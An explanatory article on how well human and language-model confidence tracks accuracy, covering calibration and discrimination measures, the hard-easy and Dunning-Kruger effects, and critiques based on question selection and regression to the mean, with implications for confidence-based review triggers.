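# The hard-easy effect, the Dunning-Kruger effect and the confidence AI models report

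## What confidence, calibration and overconfidence mean

Confidence is the probability that a person or an AI model gives to its own answer being right. Psychologists have compared people's confidence with their accuracy for decades, and researchers now do the same with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People cannot check everything a model writes, so an organisation may set a review trigger, a rule that sends an answer to a person when the model's confidence in it falls below a set level. Researchers have designed such rules for content moderation (*LLM Performance Predictors*, 2026) and financial question answering (*Confidently Wrong*, 2026). A review trigger helps only if low confidence tends to go with wrong answers. Does this still hold on the tasks where the model makes the most mistakes?

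Two findings about people give reason to doubt the confidence that AI models report. The hard-easy effect is that people are overconfident on hard sets of questions, and less overconfident or often underconfident on easy ones. The Dunning-Kruger effect, named after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, is that the people who score lowest on a test overestimate themselves most. In both, self-assessment is worst where performance is weakest, so people cite them when they ask how far to trust a model on work beyond its competence. But both findings concern the average level of confidence, while a rule that sends low-confidence answers for review depends on how confidence ranks the answers. A model can be overconfident on average and still give every correct answer higher confidence than every wrong one.

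### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated judge is right on 80% of the answers in which it has 80% confidence. Calibration can only be assessed over a set of answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and gets 70% of its answers right. This model is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

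Overconfidence on a set of questions is average confidence minus the share of answers that are right. A negative value means underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so their overconfidence was 9 percentage points.

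Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its average level. Psychologists who measure it within one person call it metacognitive sensitivity. To see how it differs from the other two, suppose two judges answer the same ten questions, and each gets the first six right and the last four wrong.

| Answers | Outcome | Judge A's confidence | Judge B's confidence |
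|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 30% |
| 7 to 10 | wrong | 60% | 30% |

Both judges average 60% confidence and get 60% of their answers right, so neither is overconfident. Judge A's numbers don't help in choosing which answers to check. Checking the five answers on which Judge B reported 30% confidence would find all four of Judge B's mistakes and only one correct answer.

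The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random confidence would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 such pairs. Judge A ties on all of them, which gives 0.5. Judge B ranks 20 pairs correctly and ties on four, which gives 22 out of 24, or about 0.92.

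Most work on language models reports calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

The sum runs over the bins b, n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Judge A has a single bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0. Judge B has two bins. Every answer in the 90% bin is right, and one in five is right in the 30% bin. Both gaps are 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10. Judge A therefore scores better on this measure, even though its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

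ECE also hides the direction of the error, because it uses the absolute size of each gap. A judge who claimed 80% on all ten answers would be overconfident by 20 points, and one who claimed 40% would be underconfident by 20, but both would have an ECE of 0.20. That is why Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately. In the overconfidence score, however, gaps in opposite directions cancel. Judge B scores zero despite being underconfident at high confidence levels and overconfident at low ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that ECE changes with the choice of bins, which authors rarely justify.

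Judge A has real counterparts. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several sources of confidence for a small open model with two billion parameters on 10,705 questions, nearly all of them reading comprehension. The confidence that the model wrote out when asked had an ECE of 0.07 but an AUROC of 0.57, little better than chance. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity had a much worse ECE, 0.22, but an AUROC of 0.88. A standard rescaling then cut the classifier's ECE to 0.006. Rescaling of this kind moves every number along one rising curve, so it does not change the order of the answers. Given past results on similar questions, an engineer can therefore use it to repair poor calibration but not poor discrimination. That limit is mathematical, whereas one model of this size is weak evidence about what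 larger models can report.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as the less useful measure for deployment, because a model could raise all its confidence scores by the same amount without changing its AUROC. Alves and Vermeersch hold that a threshold needs discrimination. The two positions suit different uses. A reader who takes "90% sure" at face value depends on calibration, while an organisation that sets a review threshold from past results can tolerate inflated confidence, provided that the wrong answers get the lowest scores.

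### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used the word overconfidence for more than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three meanings. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is overrating your performance relative to other people's, as when a student thinks she got the best score in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. Psychologists typically test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. The ranges contain the correct number less than half the time.

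The same person can be overconfident in one sense and underconfident in another. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, imagine someone who is sure of having scored below 60% on an exam and come last, but who in fact got 75% and finished around the middle. That person underestimates, underplaces and is overprecise. Hard tasks make people overestimate their own scores but not overplace themselves. In one of Prims and Moore's experiments, 183 people guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. When a guess had to fall within 3 pounds to count as correct, participants overestimated their own scores by an average of 1.3 points out of ten and placed themselves 0.3 points too low relative to others. With a margin of 40 pounds, they underestimated their scores by 1.9 points and placed themselves 0.4 points too high.

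Asking someone how sure they are of a single answer does not measure overplacement, and it cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Moore and Healy give the example of a quiz question on whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure of "precious stone" overestimates their chance of having scored the point and also holds a belief too firmly, but these are the same mistake. To separate the two, a researcher has to ask how many questions in a whole set the person thinks they got right, and how certain they are of that total. A person can then underestimate their score and still be far too certain of the estimate.

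Michael and colleagues asked models about their confidence in single answers, and they acknowledge this limit. Studies of the Dunning-Kruger pattern usually ask people to estimate their total score or their rank among peers, so looking for that pattern in a model's confidence about single answers means using a different measure.

### Regression to the mean

Much of the argument about the hard-easy effect and the Dunning-Kruger effect concerns regression to the mean, a statistical regularity that does not depend on psychology. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other.

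Suppose a class takes equally hard tests on Monday and Tuesday and averages 60 out of 100 on both. Each score depends on skill and on luck, such as a good guess or a bad night's sleep. The students who scored 40 on Monday were, on average, unlucky. Their skill carries over to Tuesday but their bad luck does not, so their average rises to perhaps 50. For the same reason, the students who scored 80 on Monday fall to an average of perhaps 70. Nobody has learned or forgotten anything. If scores are equally spread out on both days, the correlation between the tests determines how far each group moves. A correlation of 0.5 halves a group's average distance from 60, as in this example, and a perfect correlation leaves it unchanged. The same effect appears when the days are compared in reverse, so the students who scored lowest on Tuesday had, on average, done better on Monday.

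The same thing happens if, instead of taking Tuesday's test, each student guesses their Monday score. The guess is another imperfect measure of the same performance, so the lowest scorers will tend to guess closer to the middle and appear to overestimate themselves, while the highest scorers will appear to underestimate themselves. This also applies to sets of questions. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it falls less than accuracy does on hard sets and rises less on easy ones. Michael and colleagues call this the most parsimonious explanation of the hard-easy effect in people. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the hard-easy effect or the Dunning-Kruger effect remains after accounting for this statistical effect. Even if the cause is statistical, confidence on hard sets is still too high, so it is no safer to act on.

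### Where a model's confidence comes from

Researchers can ask a person taking a quiz how certain they feel about an answer. With a language model, researchers have to decide which quantity to treat as confidence, and there are three common choices.

The simplest measure is stated confidence, a number the model writes when asked. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ask the model for its best guess and a probability from 0 to 1 that the guess is right. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) instead shows the model its finished answer and then asks for a score from 0 to 100. Stated confidence works with any model that takes text, but it is coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had the open model Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive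 or negative. It used only eight different confidence values in the whole set, and more than half of its labels had a confidence of exactly 95%, so a threshold for review could not separate those labels from one another.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every possible next one. Multiplying the token probabilities of an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This product tends to be lower for longer answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is its cube root, 0.71. The geometric mean measures how expected the wording was, which is only a proxy for whether the answer is true. A variant called P(True) addresses truth more directly. The researcher shows the model its own answer,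 asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability of the token that stands for "true".

These probabilities depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models to four question sets fixed and changed only that text. The answers' token probabilities averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the longer prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. Average confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set with the bare question, and above it in all 20 with the longer prompt. The same answers could therefore be taken as evidence of underconfidence or overconfidence, depending on the prompt. The probabilities also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably after the longer prompt, with the AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76.

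Michael and colleagues obtained token probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-4o but could not get them for its reasoning model o3. They also found that these probabilities are a poor measure of confidence when a model writes out its reasoning first. Once the model has written that the answer must be C, it will almost certainly produce the token C next, so that token's probability is high even if the reasoning was weak.

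The remaining method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its wording, and use the share of replies that agree as its confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew four replies per question, which allows only a few possible values and takes four times as much computation as a single reply. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. On their four classification tasks, Qwen3-32B's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.62 for its token probabilities and 0.57 for agreement among its replies. None of the three separates right answers from wrong ones well, and a different prompt might change their order. Stated confidence is the closest match to what psychologists ask of people, and Michael and colleagues base their claim that models show a hard-easy effect on it.

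## The view that people lose sight of their errors where skill runs out

In the 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff compared people's stated confidence with how often their answers were right, and concluded that confidence falls too little when questions get harder. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, made a related claim about people rather than questions, that someone who lacks a skill also lacks the means to notice it. Both pairs interpreted their results as a real failure of judgement. Critics reply that question selection and noise can produce the same averages, but the evidence also includes experiments in which changing what people did or knew changed their confidence.

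### Confidence falls less than accuracy

In most of the early experiments, the researcher asked a question with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The person picked one and wrote down the probability that the pick was right, from 50% to 100%. The scale started at 50% because a pure guess between two answers is right half the time.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 paper *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* included tasks that almost nobody could do. In one, people looked at 12 children's drawings and judged whether each came from Europe or Asia. They got 53% right but averaged 68% confidence, according to Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. In another, people studied stock market charts and predicted whether each stock would be up or down three weeks later, and got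 47% right. Someone who recognized their own ignorance would have given a confidence close to 50% every time. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips described the same experiments in their 1976 review, *Calibration of Probabilities*, and found no sign of calibration in either task.

A little knowledge improved calibration when two groups judged whether handwriting samples came from Europeans or Americans. Both groups first studied ten similar samples, but only one group saw them labeled. That group got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the other, which got 51% right.

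The researchers then turned to general knowledge, where difficulty varies more. Fifty doctoral students in psychology answered two-choice questions. The researchers split the questions into easy and hard by how many students got each one right, and the students into best and worst by their scores. The best students were underconfident on the easy questions, and the worst students were overconfident on the hard ones. Undergraduates who answered different questions showed much the same pattern. Mixing easy and hard questions in one long test might have distorted the confidence people reported, so the researchers also gave a hard test of 50 questions to 48 new people and an easy one to another 45. The results hardly changed.

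Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other topics. They got 76% right on both sets, and their confidence was no better calibrated on psychology. At equal accuracy, their expertise did not help them recognize the limits of their knowledge.

People did notice difficulty to some degree. Across 16 experiments by Lichtenstein and colleagues, average confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, so people were nearly always less confident on harder tasks. But average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

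In this work, the researchers had used people's answers to decide which questions were hard, which exaggerates the effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, therefore fixed difficulty in advance. Each of their 500 questions compared two numbers, such as the populations of two places, the distances of two cities from a third, or the time since two historical events. Closer numbers should be harder to compare, so they divided the larger number by the smaller and classed the half of the questions with the lower ratios as hard. The ratio predicted difficulty well, with the 35 participants getting 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones.

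They also measured how well each person tracked difficulty. They divided the rise in average confidence from the hard questions to the easy ones by the rise in accuracy. The score would be 1 for a person who tracked difficulty perfectly and 0 for one who ignored it.

| Group | Share right | Average confidence | Sensitivity to difficulty | Accuracy at which the group would be neither over- nor underconfident |
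|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 untrained people | 68% | 74% | 0.37 | about 78% |
| 15 people with earlier calibration training | 68% | 65% | 0.30 | 63% |
| 8 researchers who studied confidence | 75% | 68% | 0.60 | 58% |

The untrained people were overconfident on the test as a whole, yet 10 of the 12 were underconfident on the easy half. When they wrote 50% on an easy question, meaning they were guessing, they were right 60% of the time. Training had lowered people's numbers without making them more sensitive to difficulty. The eight researchers, who included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, knew the literature and overcorrected, and all eight were underconfident overall. Their confidence followed difficulty best, but it still changed only 60% as much as it should have. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff granted that the hard-easy effect can be described as a regression effect, which is where later critics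 start.

### Certain and wrong

The gap between confidence and accuracy was widest when people were most confident. In a typical early result, answers given with 70% confidence were right about 60% of the time, and answers given with 90% confidence about 75% of the time. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that, across several types of question, people were wrong on about 20% of the answers they called absolutely certain, and were willing to bet money on that certainty. The untrained group in the 1980 experiment did a little better, calling 22% of their answers certain and getting 15% of those wrong.

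When people gave ranges, they showed the kind of overconfidence that Moore and Healy call overprecision. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, people typically gave ranges that should have missed the true number only 2% of the time but missed it 20% to 50% of the time. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tried to reduce this overconfidence in students at Harvard Business School by showing them their results and urging them to widen their ranges. The share of misses fell from 39% to 23%, still more than ten times too high. In another experiment, people forecast quantities such as the consumer price index with years of past figures in front of them, and 42% of the true values fell outside their ranges. If they had used the lowest and highest past figures as their limits, they would have had no misses on 11 of the 14 questions.

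Some weather forecasters judged their uncertainty well. In two studies, they gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time. The ranges missed 27% of the time in one study and 21% in the other. Forecasters state probabilities every day and soon learn what happened, which may explain their skill, although forecasters in another study did badly. So overconfidence is common but not a fixed feature of human judgement.

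Koriat and colleagues looked for the cause by changing how people thought about a question before they rated their confidence. In one experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the usual way. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. This markedly improved their calibration, and the overconfidence that remained was mostly in answers with 90% or 100% confidence. In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Only the reasons against made a significant difference, which suggests that people look for supporting reasons without being asked.

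This result is hard to explain if overconfidence comes only from random error in turning a feeling into a number, because the instructions to list reasons did not mention the numbers. People seem to neglect evidence against an answer once they lean toward it. They also found such evidence hard to produce, and 11 of the 66 people who had to give a reason against their answer wrote only or mostly reasons for it. The experiment does not show that people neglect contrary evidence more as questions get harder, so it explains overconfidence better than it explains the hard-easy effect.

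### The response-criteria account

According to Koriat and colleagues, a person first feels some doubt or certainty about an answer and then translates that feeling into a number. William Ferrell and Paul McGoey proposed in 1980 that the hard-easy effect arises in the translation. Their model comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a faint signal from noise.

1. Each question gives the person a feeling of certainty of some strength. Right answers tend to come with stronger feelings than wrong ones, but the two overlap.
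2. The person divides the range of possible feelings into bands and attaches a number to each. The weakest feelings get 50% and the strongest get 100%. The dividing lines between the bands are the response criteria.
3. Suppose that the lines suit questions of moderate difficulty, so that 80% of the answers in the 80% band are right.
4. The questions get harder. Strong feelings still occur, but more of them now accompany wrong answers. To stay calibrated, the person would have to demand a stronger feeling before writing 80%.
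5. The person barely moves the lines. Average confidence falls a little, because strong feelings are rarer on hard questions, but accuracy falls much further. On easy questions the same lines produce underconfidence.

A simplified version with numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each question gives the person some evidence, which varies from question to question along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve's centre lies a distance d toward the right answer, so a larger d means easier questions. The person picks the answer that the evidence favours, and the feeling of certainty is the strength of the evidence, s, whichever way it points. The chance that an answer is right is then:

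P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ds))

When d is 0.84, the person gets 80% of the questions right. Suppose the person has learned to report exactly the right confidence on questions like these, and keeps translating feelings into numbers the same way on every other set, so an answer with a strength of 1 always gets 84% confidence.

| Share right on the whole set | Average confidence on the set | Share right among answers with 84% confidence |
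|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 76% | 62% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 85% | 93% |

Between the sets with 60% and 90% right, accuracy rises by 30 points and average confidence by 9, a sensitivity of 0.3. The untrained people in the 1980 experiment scored 0.37, close to the 0.3 expected of someone who never moved the lines. On the children's drawings, where people did little better than chance, the model gives about 75% confidence. People reported 68%, which suggests that they moved their lines somewhat, but not nearly enough.

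The person in this model has a sound sense of certainty but makes errors when turning it into a number. On every set of questions where they do better than chance, their stronger feelings go with right answers more often, so their confidence still helps separate right answers from wrong ones. This separation weakens as the questions get harder and disappears only when the evidence carries no information.

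To explain why people leave the lines where they are, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff considered how they answered questions themselves. A hard question was one that left them unsure, and its difficulty did not feel like separate information they could correct for. To do better, a person would have to choose a confidence number, ask how hard that kind of question is for people in general, and then adjust the number, which goes against intuition.

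Attempts to teach people better calibration fit this explanation. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave some of their trained participants 11 sessions of 200 questions, with feedback on calibration after each. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it did not carry over to questions with different content, as one would expect if people had learned to shift all their lines at once. The trained group would have been best calibrated on a test where they got 63% right, close to the 67% they scored in their last training session. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that the group looked well calibrated mainly because the new test was about as hard as the old ones.

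*The Effects of Gender and Instructions* found that a longer explanation of the probability scale did not change people's confidence or calibration either, and took this as a sign that unfamiliarity with the scale was not the problem. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) reviewed the few methods that had reduced overconfidence and suspected that these methods steered people toward different numbers without improving their sense of how much they knew.

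### The four studies by Kruger and Dunning

The response-criteria account concerns one person facing easier and harder questions, whereas Kruger and Dunning compared people of different skill on the same questions. Participants estimated their ability and, in most of the studies, their test score as percentiles, meaning the share of other participants they thought they had beaten.

All the participants were students at Cornell University. In the humour study they rated how funny 30 jokes were, and Kruger and Dunning compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. One logic test had 20 questions in the style of the entrance exam for American law schools, and the grammar test had 20 questions on standard written English. The last study used ten problems in which a person sees several cards and a rule and must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule.

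Kruger and Dunning sorted the participants into four equal groups by score and compared each group's average percentile with its average self-estimate. Critics blame this procedure for the pattern, for example in the blog post *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*. The table gives the results for the lowest-scoring quarter.

| Test | Students | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile for ability | Estimated percentile for test score |
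|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12th | 58th | not asked |
| Logic | 45 | 12th | 68th | 62nd |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th | 61st |
| Logic (card problems) | 140 | 13th | 55th | 53rd |

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* is famous for finding that, averaged over four tests, people at the 12th percentile put themselves at the 62nd. On the 20-question logic test, the bottom quarter thought they had 14 answers right and had fewer than 10. The top quarter on that test underestimated their rank, putting their scores at the 68th percentile when they were at the 86th. The groups were small, since a quarter of 45 students is about 11 people, but the same pattern appeared on every test.

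These averages alone can't show why the low scorers were wrong. They might have judged their own work well but not known how well other students had done. Kruger and Dunning tested this by inviting the top and bottom quarters back a few weeks after the grammar test. Each student graded five other participants' tests, chosen to reflect the range of scores in the whole group, then looked at their own test again and gave new estimates.

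The low scorers did not lower their estimates of their own rank after grading five other students' tests, which suggests that they lacked more than information about other people. They also graded those tests less accurately than the top scorers, who raised their estimates of their own rank, toward the truth. Kruger and Dunning concluded that the two groups were wrong for different reasons. The best students had known how good their own answers were but had assumed that others did about as well, so seeing other people's mistakes corrected that assumption. The weakest students could not tell good answers from bad ones, in their own tests or in anyone else's.

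In the last study, Kruger and Dunning tried to teach the missing skill. After the card problems, half of the students worked through a short lesson on the logic behind them, and the other half did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged their performance on the original test again. Before the lesson, the weakest students thought they had solved about five of the ten problems, but they had solved almost none. After it, they thought they had solved about one. Their estimate of their logical ability fell from the 55th percentile to the 44th. The weakest students who did the unrelated task showed no such change.

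The lesson changed the students' view of their test scores, not the scores themselves. Kruger and Dunning took this as their best evidence that the students had lacked insight because they lacked skill. Learning the logic improved these students' skill and lowered their opinion of their earlier work. But the lesson may also have simply shown students that the problems were harder than they looked, which could make anyone lower an estimate. Even after the lesson, students at around the 13th percentile put their ability not far below the middle.

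### The dual-burden argument

Kruger and Dunning called the explanation a dual burden. Lacking a skill leads people to wrong answers and also leaves them unable to realise that the answers are wrong. The argument has four premises.

1. In some skills, a person needs the same knowledge to recognise a right answer as to produce one. Someone who does not know a rule of grammar will break it and will also fail to see the mistake on reading the sentence again.
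2. Low scorers on a test of such a skill lack much of this knowledge.
3. They therefore make more mistakes than other people and also miss a larger share of the mistakes they make.
4. People who see nothing wrong with their work assume that they did fairly well.

The lowest scorers will therefore overestimate themselves most. This conclusion depends on premise 4 more than popular accounts suggest. Without it, people who cannot judge their own work might guess too low as often as too high. Kruger and Dunning begin by observing that people hold overly favourable views of their abilities in many areas, and they claim only that the dual burden explains this "in part". Critics accept that people generally rate themselves highly, but question whether premise 3 adds anything.

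The first premise limits how far the argument reaches, as Kruger and Dunning acknowledged. It fits grammar and logic, where judging an answer means working it out again, but it fits many physical skills badly. A poor golfer can see the ball land in the lake without knowing how to hit it better. People who speak no Swedish also know that they don't speak it. The dual burden applies only when people know enough to produce an answer that seems reasonable to them and don't find out immediately that it is wrong.

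If the response-criteria account is right and people merely fail to move their dividing lines, their calibration is poor, but someone who knew how hard the questions were could correct their reported confidence. If the dual-burden account is right and people cannot recognise their mistakes, a wrong answer feels much like a right one, so their discrimination is poor as well. Both accounts can be true of the same person.

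The Dunning-Kruger pattern cannot settle whether people lose sight of their errors where skill runs out, because it rests on estimates of whole scores and ranks. Kruger and Dunning got closer with the grading task and the logic lesson. Later researchers measured metacognitive sensitivity more directly. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, for example, experts were less overconfident than other people but at least as sure of their wrong answers.

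### What the popular version gets wrong

In Kruger and Dunning's data, the top scorers rated themselves higher than the bottom scorers did. On the first logic test, for instance, the bottom quarter put their scores at the 62nd percentile, which was 50 points too high, and the top quarter put theirs at the 68th. Many people nonetheless take the Dunning-Kruger effect to mean that the ignorant are more confident than experts. A popular graph shows confidence rising to a peak after a little learning, collapsing, and then climbing slowly as expertise develops. Kruger and Dunning published no such curve, and they did not follow people as they gained experience.

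The effect concerns particular skills, and the other common mistake is to treat it as a fact about stupid people. By "incompetent", Kruger and Dunning meant less skilled than the other participants at the skill being tested. A student in the bottom quarter for grammar might be in the top quarter for logic. All the participants had been admitted to a selective university, so the person at the 12th percentile was probably well above the average for the general population. On the dual-burden account, a physics professor who takes up contract law is as exposed to the problem as anyone else.

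## The view that selection and noise produce both patterns

Critics of the hard-easy effect and the Dunning-Kruger effect mostly accept the averages, but they reject the conclusion that people have a special difficulty seeing their own errors. An experimenter who picks misleading questions can make a sensible person look overconfident, and ordinary random error in people's judgements can distort the averages in the same way.

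### Questions on which good cues fail

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, began with how someone decides which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They proposed these steps:

1. The person tries to remember. Someone who knows both populations answers with 100% confidence.
2. If memory fails, the person thinks of a wider class, such as all German cities, and looks for a cue, meaning a fact that tends to go with size in that class. A team in the top football league is one cue, and being a state capital is another.
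3. The person tries the most reliable cue first and stops at the first one that separates the two cities. That cue decides the answer.
4. The person's confidence is the share of cases in which, in their experience, the cue has pointed the right way. If no cue works, they guess and report 50%.

Gigerenzer and colleagues checked the football cue on West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in the 1988/89 season. In 91% of the pairs where only one city had a team in the top league, that city was the larger. Someone who had learned this from experience would be 91% confident in choosing that city and, on a random sample of such pairs, right 91% of the time.

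Quiz writers don't choose questions at random. Suppose the cue separates 100 pairs of cities, giving the right answer for 91 and the wrong one for 9. A writer who wants a hard quiz uses all 9 misleading pairs and only 9 of the others. Someone who relies on the cue is still 91% confident but gets half the questions right, so they look overconfident by 41 percentage points. The cue can also create a hard-easy effect. If a researcher asked about all 100 pairs and then split them by how people had done, the 91 "easy" pairs would have 100% accuracy and the 9 "hard" pairs 0%, with 91% confidence on both.

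Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected that psychologists had been using quizzes of this kind. They knew of no earlier study of confidence in general knowledge that had drawn its questions at random from a defined class. A typical quiz might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, but not whether Berlin or Rome is.

To test the idea, they drew 25 of the 65 large West German cities at random and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz about all 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 97 new students and 21 cities.

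| Questions | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, general knowledge | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 points |
| First experiment, random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |
| Second experiment, general knowledge | 56.2% | 71.6% | +15.4 points |
| Second experiment, random city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% | +2.8 points |

In the first experiment, the researchers warned half the students about overconfidence and offered half of them a prize for the best performance. Neither measure reduced overconfidence, but random sampling removed almost all of it.

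The students also estimated how many of each 50 answers they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, where they were overconfident about single answers, their estimates of the total were only about one answer too low. On the random city pairs, where their confidence in single answers was accurate, they underestimated the total by about nine. Gigerenzer and colleagues concluded that people judge a total from their experience of quizzes, which are usually tricky, and a single answer from their experience of cities. This matters for the Dunning-Kruger effect because Kruger and Dunning asked about whole scores, and someone who is overconfident in each answer can still have a realistic idea of the total.

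The random city pairs were also much easier than the quiz, so the hard-easy effect alone might explain why overconfidence vanished. To test another explanation, that people are simply better calibrated about cities, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty. They found the same overconfidence on both. But this check doesn't separate difficulty from trickiness, because picking the city questions that people often got wrong makes the set harder and also fills it with pairs on which the usual cues fail.

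Better evidence comes from hard tasks that nobody selected for being misleading. Gideon Keren had people identify letters that appeared briefly on a screen. They got 64% right with short exposures and 77% with longer ones, and overconfidence did not differ significantly from zero in either case. In another experiment, David Ronis and Frank Yates found that people were less overconfident when predicting basketball games than when answering general-knowledge questions, although the predictions were harder. The games could not have been chosen for their surprising results, because nobody had played them yet. Both results were published before Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory, so the theory did not predict them. But it can explain them, whereas an account in which people ignore difficulty implies more overconfidence on the harder task.

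They also questioned Koriat and colleagues' evidence that people neglect reasons against their answers. Asking people for a reason against their answer had reduced overconfidence by only about 2 points, and Fischhoff and MacGregor found no effect when they repeated the experiment in 1982.

Item selection does not explain all of the overconfidence. In the second experiment, 60 of the 97 students were still overconfident on the random city pairs. Harvey (1997) reviewed the debate and concluded that some overconfidence remains when researchers use representative questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues also assume that people have learned how reliable their cues are, which is plausible for German students comparing German cities but less so for people in an unfamiliar field.

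### Random error and the hard-easy effect

Confidence ratings contain random error no matter how the experimenter chooses the questions. Someone who answers the same question on two days may report 70% confidence the first time and 80% the second, because a different memory came to mind or because they turned the same feeling into a different number.

Suppose that a group takes many quizzes of varying difficulty. Accuracy and confidence both average 75% across the quizzes and vary equally widely, but random error limits the correlation between them to 0.5. By the same arithmetic that moved Monday's low scorers halfway to the middle on Tuesday, average confidence on a quiz is:

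confidence = 0.75 + 0.5 × (true success rate − 0.75)

| True success rate | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | +10 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 95% | 85% | −10 points |

This is the hard-easy effect. The group scores 0.5 on Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's measure of sensitivity to difficulty. Their untrained participants scored 0.37, and the researchers who studied confidence scored 0.60.

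The direction of the error depends on how a researcher sorts the results. In a hypothetical set of 30 quizzes, ten have a success rate of 55%, ten 75% and ten 95%, and average confidence on each quiz is also 55%, 75% or 95%. The table shows how many quizzes have each combination of success rate and confidence.

| True success rate | 55% confidence | 75% confidence | 95% confidence | Average confidence |
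|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6 quizzes | 3 quizzes | 1 quiz | 65% |
| 75% | 3 quizzes | 4 quizzes | 3 quizzes | 75% |
| 95% | 1 quiz | 3 quizzes | 6 quizzes | 85% |
| **Average success rate** | 65% | 75% | 85% | |

A researcher who sorts the 30 quizzes by accuracy finds that average confidence on the ten easiest, in the 95% row, is only 85%, and reports underconfidence. Another researcher sorts the same quizzes by confidence, finds that people got 85% right on the ten in the 95% column, and reports overconfidence. Across all 30 quizzes, average confidence equals average accuracy.

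Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this effect to explain why two lines of research reached opposite results. Psychologists who studied how people revise their opinions as evidence comes in sorted judgements by the objectively correct probability and generally found people underconfident. Those who studied calibration sorted judgements by confidence and generally found people overconfident. Random error can produce both results in people with no underlying tendency toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

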